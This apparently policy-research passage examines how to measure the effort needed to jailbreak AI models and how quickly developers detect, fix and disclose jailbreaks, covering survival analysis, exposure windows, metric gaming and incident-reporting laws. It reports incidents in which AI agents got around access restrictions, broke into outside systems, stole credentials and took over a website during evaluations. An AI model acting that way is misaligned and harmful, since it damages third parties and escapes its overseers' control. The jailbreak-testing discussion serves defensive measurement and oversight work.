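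But the June 12 statement alone gave too favourable a picture. In it, Anthropic mentioned that AISI had taken part in the testing but left out that AISI had got part of the way in a short time. A claim that nobody has succeeded means much less if one of the strongest testers was still making progress when its time ran out. AISI's partial progress doesn't contradict that claim, but the launch announcement is the better guide because it includes both.

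Anthropic worded its claim differently for the next version, Fable 5.1, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". A universal jailbreak that is very hard to operate might not be critical, so the two claims can't be compared directly.

### When computers do the searching

Expert hours matter less if software can do the experts' work. AISI's automated attack of February 2026 lowered the human effort of developing jailbreaks. Once such a tool exists, rerunning it mainly requires computing time and access to the model, so an estimate based on expert hours may be far too high for anyone who has the tool. But automated searches tend to send many requests, which gives the developer more activity to detect.

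Developers also use automated searches. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about $1 million of computing at an assumed $1.50 an hour, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tested the best one it found on CyberGym, which requires a model to reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 percent without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10 percent at first and none after OpenAI improved them.

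That is a useful result about one jailbreak, but the large amount of computing is poor evidence that few others remained, because a search can use a lot of computing and still miss them. In the same period, AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours.

### Time to jailbreak as a survival curve

Effort can also be measured in attempts, which are easier to standardise than hours. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) uses a method from medical research for studying how long patients live after treatment. The first successful jailbreak takes the place of death, and the number of attempts takes the place of time.

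If T is the attempt on which a jailbreak first succeeds, the survival curve gives the chance that the safeguards are still holding after t attempts:

S(t) = P(T > t)

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.99 for one attempt, 0.99 × 0.99 for two, and 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, for 100. The attacker therefore has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

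| Attempts | Safeguards still holding | Attacker has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% |

Suppose instead that a tester has 100 prompts, of which one always works and 99 never do. The success rate on a single attempt is again 1 percent, but repeating a prompt doesn't help the attacker. After 100 repeats of each, only one prompt has worked, so the survival curve drops to 99 percent on the first attempt and stays there. The ordinary success rate is the same for this model and the one in the table, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

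Testers have to stop at some point, and if a prompt has failed ten times by then, they know only that T is more than ten. Statisticians call such a result censored. Censored results should be kept, because the prompts that never worked are the best evidence that the safeguards hold. The standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, uses them by multiplying together the share of remaining prompts that fail at each attempt. If 12 of 60 prompts succeed on the first attempt, 80 percent fail. If six of the remaining 48 succeed on the second, 87.5 percent of those fail, and the estimated share of prompts that still have not succeeded is 0.8 × 0.875, or 70 percent.

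The hazard is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. In this example, it falls from 20 percent on the first attempt to 12.5 percent on the second.

Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to each of three small open-weight models, repeating each prompt word for word up to ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. After ten attempts, 48 percent of the prompts had still not worked on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, compared with 90 percent on Meta's Llama 3.2 and 93 percent on Alibaba's Qwen 3. On Phi-3 Mini, the chance that a prompt that had not yet worked would succeed on the next attempt also fell as the attempts continued.

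Topol interprets a rising hazard as a sign that the model is weakening under attack, and a falling hazard as a sign that a model that resists the first attempts will probably resist later ones. The second interpretation is reasonable as a prediction about a particular prompt, but the model itself cannot have changed, because every attempt started from scratch. More likely, the hazard fell because some prompts were easier than others and succeeded early, so the prompts that remained were harder.

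Repeated attempts also magnify the judge's mistakes. Topol used a language model to decide whether each answer was harmful, and it disagreed with human labels in 17 percent of test cases. A judge that mislabeled 1 percent of harmless answers as jailbreaks would wrongly mark almost 10 percent of prompts as jailbroken within ten attempts. That error would be about as large as the whole effect Topol recorded for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. Someone should check each apparent success by hand before drawing the curve.

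Topol calls the work preliminary, and the models ran on a laptop without the classifiers that protect commercial services, so the figures don't show how hard it is to jailbreak ChatGPT or Claude. But the method would also improve how expert hours are reported. Suppose 20 experts each have ten hours, five of them find a jailbreak after an average of six hours, and the other 15 find nothing. Reporting only the six-hour average would leave out the 15 who failed. A survival curve would show that 75 percent of the experts had still not found a jailbreak after ten hours.

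### From effort to risk

To judge whether a model is safe enough to release, a developer needs an argument linking the hours it takes to find a jailbreak to the harm that could result. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets one out as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In the example, a hypothetical developer has experts attack the safeguards and estimates the effort needed to get past them. The developer then puts that estimate into a model of how much such obstacles would deter misuse, and keeps updating the result after release so that it can respond if the risk rises.

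As an example with invented numbers, suppose 500 people a year want to misuse a model for a certain kind of attack. Of these, 300 would give up after an hour, 150 after ten hours and 50 after a hundred. One in 100 of those who get the model's help then carries out an attack they could not have managed without it.

| Time needed to jailbreak the model | People who get help each year | Expected attacks each year |
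|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 500 | 5 |
| 7 hours | 200 | 2 |
| 50 hours | 50 | 0.5 |

Going from ten minutes to seven hours multiplies the effort by about 40 but prevents only three of the five attacks expected each year. The benefit depends on how many people give up in between, and a developer can't learn that from red-teaming. The people who would persist for 50 hours may be more skilled than the rest, in which case one in 100 is too low for them. If one of them posts a working jailbreak online, everybody else needs only minutes, and the expected rate returns to five attacks a year until the developer blocks that jailbreak.

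Anthropic made a similar argument, without the numbers, when it released Fable 5. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. So the effort required can't justify the release by itself. Needing 50 hours to find a jailbreak is a serious obstacle if the model's developer notices the attempts on the first day, but a much smaller one if it notices after two months.

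AISI argues more modestly that making jailbreaks harder to find is worthwhile even if the safeguards will one day fail. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so someone will eventually offer the same ability without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on today's best models can still delay when criminals get that ability cheaply, which gives defenders time to prepare.

### Hours without success

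If testers find a jailbreak in six hours, six hours was enough for those people with that access. If they find nothing, the result is harder to interpret. Anthropic's external bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If each hour of work had the same chance of success, zero successes in 1,000 hours would rule out an average search time below about 330 hours, with 95 percent confidence. The average could still be less than 1,000 hours, because the testers may have been unlucky.

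That assumption is generous too. If 100 people spend ten hours each, the total is 1,000 hours, but nobody has reached their 50th hour. Many of them will have learned the same things and tried the same ideas. One expert who works for 50 hours might find a jailbreak that all of them missed.

An attacker's skill matters at least as much. AISI's progress in a brief test suggests its experts worked faster than the typical bounty participant, though they may also have had better access. After an intermediate version of Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers withstood a bug bounty, outside experts broke it. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff to develop a jailbreak like the one that took seven hours.

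The hours needed to find a jailbreak are most informative when the same team tests successive versions of a system with the same access and the same definition of success. Under those conditions, a rise from six hours to 60 would be strong evidence of better safeguards, provided the team had not run out of ideas. Developers could make such comparisons possible by publishing, for each test, how many people took part, how long each worked and what they could see.

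## Measuring how fast developers detect and respond

Someone who spends 50 hours finding a jailbreak may be able to use it for a day or for a year, depending on when the developer notices and how it responds. Developers and researchers sometimes announce that a repair took "one day" or "three days". To judge such a figure, a reader needs to know when the count began and what the developer had achieved by the end.

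### Seven dates for one jailbreak

Suppose criminals start using a jailbreak to get ransomware from a hosted model. A complete record of the incident would have seven dates. The days in this example are invented.

| Day | Point on the timeline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First use | Someone gets a harmful answer with the jailbreak |
| 20 | First knowledge | A researcher's report reaches the developer |
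| 21 | Acknowledgement | A member of staff replies to the researcher |
| 22 | Confirmation | An engineer reproduces the jailbreak |
| 25 | First mitigation | The developer blocks it |
| 39 | Verified fix | Testers find that variants and new prompts using the technique fail too |
| 45 | Notice to others | The developer tells other companies or the public |

The three intervals that matter most are differences between these dates:

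Time to detect = first knowledge − first use = 20 − 0 = 20 days

Time to mitigate = first mitigation − first knowledge = 25 − 20 = 5 days

Exposure window = first mitigation − first use = 25 − 0 = 25 days

Suppose a developer notices a jailbreak 20 days after criminals start using it, then takes five days to respond. The developer can truthfully announce a five-day response, although criminals had the jailbreak for 25 days. If it had noticed on day 2 and taken ten days to respond, criminals would have had the jailbreak for only 12 days, even though the response took twice as long.

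These calculations assume that the block on day 25 stops the jailbreak. If it stops only the wording in the report, the exposure window stays open until day 39.

The period of exposure starts when the developer deploys the vulnerable model, which may be months before anyone finds the jailbreak. First use is a better starting point for estimating harm, because nobody misuses the jailbreak before then, but it is hard to date because the developer has to search its stored conversations. If the developer deletes conversations after 30 days and the oldest remaining one already contains the jailbreak, it should record the time to detect as "at least 30 days".

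First knowledge should be dated from when a report arrives, even if nobody opens it for a week. Otherwise a developer could shorten its measured response time by opening reports later. An automated reply, which is all Barton-Cooper says he got from xAI, shouldn't count as an acknowledgement.

Sometimes the developer finds a weakness before any attacker does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks that the company runs against its own browser agent to find weaknesses first. In such cases the time to detect is negative, or undefined if no attacker ever finds the weakness. Developers should list these cases separately, because a negative number in an average would offset a late discovery elsewhere. A developer that finds a weakness early can still be slow to respond. If it finds a jailbreak ten days before the first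 use and blocks it five days after that use, it has taken 15 days to respond and allowed five days of misuse.

### How much misuse a delay allows

A simple model turns the exposure window into an estimate of harm:

Expected successful misuses = attempts per day × success rate × exposure window in days

With 40 attempts a day, a 10 percent success rate and a window of 25 days, the developer should expect 40 × 0.1 × 25 = 100 successful misuses.

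| | Time to detect | Time to mitigate | Exposure window | Expected misuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 days | 5 days | 25 days | 100 |
| Response twice as fast | 20 days | 2.5 days | 22.5 days | 90 |
| Detection twice as fast | 10 days | 5 days | 15 days | 60 |

Detection took four times as long as mitigation, so halving the time to detect prevents four times as many misuses as halving the time to mitigate. A developer in this position would probably gain more by spending its next dollar on monitoring than on faster repairs.

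The model assumes that the number of attempts per day and the success rate stay constant, that the block stops every later attempt, and that all successes are equally bad. The attempts don't have to be independent, but if they come in bursts, the true number could be far from 100.

The least realistic assumption is that attempts come at a constant rate. Suppose people make one attempt a day for the first five days and the rate doubles every five days as word spreads. They make 155 attempts in 25 days, 80 of them in the last five, after the developer has received the report. The response period is then a fifth of the window but includes more than half of the attempts, so a fast response matters much more once a jailbreak is circulating. If a single group instead gets the answer it wanted on day 3 and stops, nothing the developer does on day 20 or day 25 prevents that misuse.

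If the measure on day 25 is only a partial block that cuts the success rate from 10 to 2 percent, and the verified fix follows on day 39, the developer should expect about 11 more misuses (40 × 0.02 × 14). When the rates change, the developer can calculate each period separately and add the results.

Because the model treats all successes as equally bad, the estimate is only useful for comparing jailbreaks of similar severity.

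### Cases that are still open

Suppose a developer receives five jailbreak reports. It fixes four of them after 1, 2, 3 and 4 days, and the fifth is still open after 60 days. The average for closed cases is 2.5 days, but this leaves out the case that people should worry about most. It also gives the developer an incentive to leave the fifth jailbreak open, because fixing it on day 61 would raise the average to 14.2 days.

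The survival methods used for counting attempts also solve this problem. Here the event is the fix and time runs in days. The developer counts what share of the reports is still open:

| Days since the report | Fixes that day | Share still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 5 open cases | 4/5 = 80% |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 4/5 × 3/4 = 60% |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 40% |
| 4 | 1 of 2 | 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 20% |
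| 60 | None | 20% |

The median is day 3, the first day on which no more than half of the cases remain open. It stays at 3 whether the last case takes 61 days or 600. That makes it a stable measure of the typical case, but a reader who saw only the median wouldn't know that one jailbreak has worked for two months. The developer should therefore also publish the share of cases still open after, say, 30 days, and the age of the oldest.

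Recent reports need the same care. If a sixth report arrived a day and a half ago and is still unfixed, the Kaplan-Meier method counts it among the open cases only for that day and a half. The estimated share of reports still open after two days becomes 5/6 × 3/4, or 62.5 percent.

If a developer fixed four of ten reports and left the other six open for 60 days, the curve showing the share of reports still open would never fall below 60 percent. The developer would have to report that the median time to fix had not yet been reached, even if the four closed cases took an average of 2.5 days.

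The method assumes that developers will fix issues tracked only briefly at about the same pace as the others. That is reasonable for an issue reported yesterday, but not for one the developer has decided never to fix. Such an issue should be counted as open until the end of the measurement period.

### The response times that companies and researchers have published

Published response times are scarce, and the clearest ones concern flaws in products built around a model.

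| Flaw | Time | Source | What the clock measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, combined with an attack that hijacks the agent (2025) | Within one business day | OpenAI, which made the repair | From CAISI's report to a fix |
| A weakness in the temporary machines behind ChatGPT's agent mode (2025) | Confirmed the same day, patched within two weeks | Aurascape, which found it | From the report on August 4 to a patch |
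| AgentForger, which let an attacker direct a hidden agent using the victim's connected services | Accepted within a day, fixed in three or four days | SecurityWeek, on a finding by the firm Zenity | From the report on June 4, or perhaps from acceptance, to a fix on June 8 |

The one-day repair is impressive if "fixed" means the whole attack stopped working, but OpenAI doesn't define the word or say how it tested the repair. "One business day" can also mean three days if a report arrives on a Friday.

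SecurityWeek writes that OpenAI accepted the AgentForger finding within a day and fixed it within three days, but also gives dates four days apart. Both are possible if the three days began when OpenAI accepted the report. Moving the starting point by a day hardly matters here, but it would change a ranking of companies that all respond within a week.

The second flaw comes closest to a jailbreak, since Aurascape says it could have let users bypass safeguards and misuse the feature. But it was a weakness in the software environment, limited to one user's session. None of the three cases was a plain jailbreak. Like EchoLeak, they involved software around the model that engineers could change, so the response times may be much shorter than the time needed to retrain a classifier and check it against new prompts.

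They are probably also among the better results. A company has good reason to announce a quick repair, and a security firm that wants to work with that company again has little reason to embarrass it. Aurascape gave its account in a press release, where its head of marketing applauded OpenAI's rapid response. Academics tend to give less flattering accounts. Piao and colleagues mention researchers who told several commercial providers that a single invisible piece of text could disrupt their language-processing systems. The researchers got little response, and most providers had not fixed the problem at the time.

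The table doesn't show when anyone first exploited the three flaws, or whether anyone did, so readers can't calculate an exposure window for any of them. They can calculate only how quickly OpenAI acted after a friendly researcher explained the problem.

Even less information is available on response times for jailbreaks. OpenAI's staff met UK AISI's testers roughly weekly during the biological tests of 2025, which suggests fairly quick repairs, but neither OpenAI nor UK AISI gave times for the dozen or more reports OpenAI received. OpenAI and Anthropic could provide figures from their biological bounties, since both companies must know when each submission arrived. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the confidentiality agreements keep policymakers and the public from knowing how quickly developers respond.

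### When an agent acts without permission

Some of the best-documented delays of 2026 followed incidents in which a model broke into somebody else's computers while its developer or a partner was running it for training or testing. These incidents did not involve jailbreaks. The developer already had the evidence in its own logs, and the people who most needed to know were outside the company. Averaging these incidents together with jailbreaks would make both harder to understand, but the same dates apply to both.

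In June, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. It got around the restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and reached non-public files. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models during cybersecurity tests and describes them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

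| | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Anthropic, evaluation breaches |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised access | June 18 | April, for the earliest |
| Developer learns of it | August 11 | July 24 |
| Developer contacts the victims | September 10 | July 27, though it could reach only two of three |
| Public learns of it | September 23, from the prime minister | July 30, from Anthropic |
| Time to detect | 54 days | At least 85 days for the earliest |
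| From knowledge to notice | 30 days | 3 days |

The dates for Medicare come mainly from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, which puts the whole delay at 84 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents released in the Australian parliament, reports that the break-in began around 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on June 19 and that OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, just under 83 days later. The count of 84 seems to start on an American date and end on an Australian one. A one-day difference matters little in this case, but it would matter if the law required notice within 72 hours.

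OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to detect the break-ins. They began looking through old records only after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's search was harder because it reviewed billions of runs, while Anthropic reviewed 141,006. The size of the search may excuse some of the 54 days, but not the 30 days OpenAI took to tell anyone in Australia after finding the Medicare incident. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

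That explanation is weaker because the eventual notice was inaccurate. In its email of September 10, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Its fuller statement later that month, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning in August and corrected it as it learned more. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

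The Australian side also lost time. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked once a day. Staff saw the email about 35 hours after it arrived, began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, concedes that the agency could manage the inbox better and notes that it attracts hoaxes (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). A sender with an urgent message should therefore keep trying until a person answers, and should record both when the message was sent and when the person answered.

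The victims might never have found out without these notices. Neither organisation Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. Australia's investigation will also examine why the government's systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

One of Anthropic's incidents shows that even a very short exposure can do damage. A model published a malicious software package in a public library, whose security system removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run the package, and the model had stolen credentials from one that belonged to a security company. It used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic learned of the package only after the library had removed it.

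OpenAI reports that in a separate incident during tests by UK AISI, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. That is a fast response, but the hour doesn't include any time the activity went undetected.

### How to improve the figures without responding faster

Once a response time affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to lower it, and it can often do so without making anyone safer. Even if no one lies, staff given a seven-day target for closing reports may close the hard ones too early.

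The policies that Piao and colleagues studied gave reasons for refusing AI reports, including too little demonstrable impact (eight instances), expected model behaviour (seven), results that nobody could reproduce consistently (five) and flaws that the company could not patch (two). All of these can be fair, but requiring consistent reproduction can exclude a jailbreak that works one time in twenty, and refusing reports of unpatchable flaws leaves out those that stay dangerous longest.

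Suppose a developer receives ten reports, fixes four within four days and closes the other six on the first day as "not reproducible". It can say that it closed every report within four days, although it fixed only 40 percent of them. The developer should therefore publish separate figures for fixed and rejected reports. If a researcher later shows that one of the six was real, the developer should measure its response time from the original report, not from the day it reopened the report.

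A developer can also improve its score by lowering a report's severity. For example, if a developer aims to fix high-severity jailbreaks within seven days and does so for six out of ten, it scores 60 percent. If it then reclassifies the four late ones as medium, its score rises to 100 percent. The new ratings may be right, since engineers learn more about a jailbreak as they work on it. Publishing the first and last ratings, with a reason for each change, would let readers see whether ratings tend to fall just before a deadline.

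How a developer classifies a case may determine whether any of its dates become public. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki site in the spring and that OpenAI officials knew about it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the takeover because it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. A measure of how fast a company discloses security incidents would therefore omit this case, though there is no evidence that OpenAI chose the label to keep it quiet.

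The third method is to count a partial block as a fix. In the example at the start, the developer could filter the exact wording on day 25 and record a five-day repair, even though variants kept working until day 39. Reporting separate dates for the first mitigation and the verified fix makes this much harder to hide.

A developer can do well on time to detect by not looking for incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have long detection times because they searched their old records and published what they found. A company that never searched has no detection times for old cases to report, and may seem to have had no incidents. Readers should therefore ask how far back a developer searched, and be wary of penalizing one for finding an old case. Secretly testing each company's monitoring with a known jailbreak would give a fairer comparison, because the date of first use would be certain.

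A developer can respond quickly by blocking far too much. For example, it could stop a jailbreak for ransomware within an hour by refusing every question about computer security. Anyone reporting a response time should therefore also report the change in how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### What a comparable report would contain

A useful public report would have one entry for each confirmed jailbreak, and would include:

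- an identifier, the affected models and versions, and whether the jailbreak is narrow or universal
- the first and final severity ratings, with the scale used
- all seven dates, in one stated time zone, with unknown dates marked as unknown
- how the developer learned of the jailbreak, whether from a researcher, its own monitoring, another company or a public post
- the results of tests on the original prompt, variants and new prompts, with the number of attempts
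- the effect of the repair on harmless requests
- whether the case is fixed, partly blocked, open or refused

It would also give totals for all reports received, including those the developer rejected, so that the developer could not improve its figures by confirming fewer jailbreaks. For each severity level, readers would want the median time to mitigate with open cases included, the share still open after 7, 30 and 90 days, and the age of the oldest open case. If a developer has only three severe jailbreaks in a year, the individual dates are more informative than a median.

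None of this requires publishing a working prompt or a harmful answer. The developer could delay publishing an entry while the jailbreak still works, but should include it in the totals from the start. An outside auditor could compare a sample of entries with the developer's emails and logs, since outsiders can't otherwise check when a report arrived.

No developer appears to publish such a report for jailbreaks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for such figures, which they say would give regulators a basis for mandatory deadlines. Regulators would find it hard to set sensible deadlines without knowing how long repairs take now.

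The nearest thing to a measure of response time is OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026 with six reports of models behaving in ways the company did not intend. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no target for complex cases, which include incidents that affect other organisations. Delay can do the most harm in those incidents, although OpenAI says it intends to give an initial notice as soon as possible.

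The framework covers misalignment, not jailbreaks, and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. The company warns that the reports are individual examples and not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). But the reports show that a developer can describe its own failures on a regular schedule, and it could add similar dated entries for jailbreaks.

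## Deadlines in law and in company commitments

Publishing the dates of jailbreak fixes is voluntary, but some developers must now report serious incidents to the authorities within hours or days. These reporting duties rarely apply to jailbreaks, because nearly all of them apply only after harm has happened. They also set no deadline for fixing the problem.

### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the strictest part of the Code, assumes that only 5 to 15 companies will be subject to those duties. Companies that sign the chapter agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission.

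A signatory to the EU's AI Code of Practice must report an incident within two days of becoming aware of it if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, or if there are reasonable grounds to suspect this, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code treats other harms, such as serious harm to someone's health, separately.

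California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

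- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

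A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions but a much shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In late October, Public.Law's *N.Y. General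 Business Law Section 1421* still listed January 1, 2027 as the effective date.

New York's time limit starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't gain time by delaying a formal decision. California's time limit starts at discovery, although an analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as 15 days from the incident itself. If an incident happened on March 1 and the developer discovered it on March 20, the deadline would be April 4 under the statute but March 16 under the analysis's wording, four days before the discovery.

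California and New York both let a developer file an amended report later, so it has little excuse for waiting until it has every fact, as OpenAI did for 30 days after finding the Medicare breach. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report. New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, "large" means annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of these models must report too, but these fines don't apply to them.

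Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software products, has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists three deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw in its product is being exploited, and a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning this. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

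| Rules | What the developer must report | Who receives the report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | AI Office | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | When the company becomes aware |
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovery |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief |
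| Cyber Resilience Act, EU | Exploited flaws and severe security incidents in products | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days for an exploited flaw | Awareness for the first two steps, a fix for the third |

The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover a hosted model that people use only through a website. It covers products that companies place on the EU market, and covers remote processing only when the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to work. A phone app or desktop coding tool is a product, so the Act could also cover the model behind it. It is less clear how regulators would treat a flaw in a chatbot that people can use in both an app and a browser.

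### A universal jailbreak with no known harm

Suppose a researcher reports a universal jailbreak that gets a hosted model to help with many kinds of cyberattack. The developer confirms it on Monday, March 1, 2027, and finds no sign in its stored conversations that anyone else has used the jailbreak. The developer has signed the EU Code and is large enough to be subject to the fines in both states.

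The developer doesn't have to report the jailbreak as a serious incident under the Code. The AI Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, requires an actual outcome, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Someone could argue that the jailbreak is a serious cybersecurity breach, which would trigger the five-day reporting deadline, and the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open. But the argument seems weak, because this jailbreak gave nobody access to the developer's systems or data.

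The two state laws don't require a report either, because nobody has been hurt. The only harmless incidents they cover are those in which a model deceives its developer, and here a user tricked the model. Even if the model is part of a product, the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply because no attacker has exploited the jailbreak.

So none of the four sets of rules requires the developer to tell anyone about the most worrying kind of jailbreak. The Code still requires the developer to keep assessing and reducing the risks from its model, and the jailbreak is clearly relevant to that.

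If a gang used the jailbreak to write ransomware and then attacked hospitals itself, the incident might not qualify under California or New York law, even if more than 50 people died, because the gang directed the attack. The laws cover expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction even when a person is in charge, but they cover cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The EU Code would probably apply to the hospital attack because it has no such condition.

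Suppose instead that a criminal uses the jailbreak to have an unsupervised agent attack a power grid, causing $2 billion of damage and irreversible disruption. The developer learns of this at noon on March 1. It would have to report to the AI Office by March 3, to New York by noon on March 4 and to California by March 16. If lives were still in danger, it would also have to alert a suitable authority by noon on March 2.

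The report to the AI Office would have to cover any safeguards the attacker got around and any near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This information would help investigators, but it would be more useful to the AI Office before the attack.

Prompt injection fits the Cyber Resilience Act better. If attackers used hidden instructions to steal files through a desktop assistant, they would be exploiting a flaw in a product, and the manufacturer would have to send its first warning within 24 hours.

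The two state laws also use a different baseline from CJS, Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks. The laws exclude risks from information that is already public in much the same form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model" (foundation models are general-purpose AI models). If a rival's model gives the same help, a developer could rate a jailbreak CJS-0 on that basis, but couldn't use it as a reason to avoid reporting a catastrophe in California.

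### Reporting on time without fixing anything

A developer that reported the power-grid attack to all three authorities on time could leave the jailbreak working on March 17 without missing any of these deadlines. It might be breaking other duties, since signatories of the EU Code agree to address serious incidents "as appropriate", but that wording sets no deadline.

The last step of the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. This doesn't limit how long the repair can take. A manufacturer that took six months to fix a flaw would have another 14 days to send its report. The Act separately requires manufacturers to fix flaws without delay, but doesn't set a fixed number of days.

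The US government sets repair deadlines for its own agencies. According to *Policy Pulse*, agencies now have three days to deal with the highest-risk entries in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. This deadline binds the agency that runs the software, not the company that makes it. An agency that uses a hosted model has no patch to install, so the most it could do about a jailbreak is stop using the model or limit the model's access.

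### What the companies promise

Anthropic made its main promises about response times on June 30, 2026, when the government lifted export controls on Fable 5. It said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It would begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak immediately after confirming the severity. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the appropriate parts of government, and give government experts the new safeguards to test.

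Anthropic's commitment to act "immediately" is weaker than it seems, because the clock starts only when the company confirms a report's severity. If a report arrives on Friday evening and confirmation takes four days, Anthropic can keep its promise by starting work on Tuesday evening. It has promised only to begin deploying a preliminary measure, with no date for finishing it or for a full repair. Anthropic's July draft of the CJS scale doesn't attach a response time to any of the five levels, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak one level below the top has even less indication of when the company will respond.

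The companies' safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks, deal mainly with an earlier stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies as of December 2025. Anthropic's framework at the time specified the safeguards required for each level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capabilities, and also during development for "Critical" capabilities. Google DeepMind's identifies the capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation.

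These are conditions for developing or releasing a model. If a universal jailbreak later defeats the safeguards, the model arguably no longer meets them. But none of the nine elements METR compares is a time limit for restoring safeguards after release. The comparison is also out of date for Anthropic, which rewrote its framework in February 2026.

| Promise | Does it contain a number? | Who can check it? |
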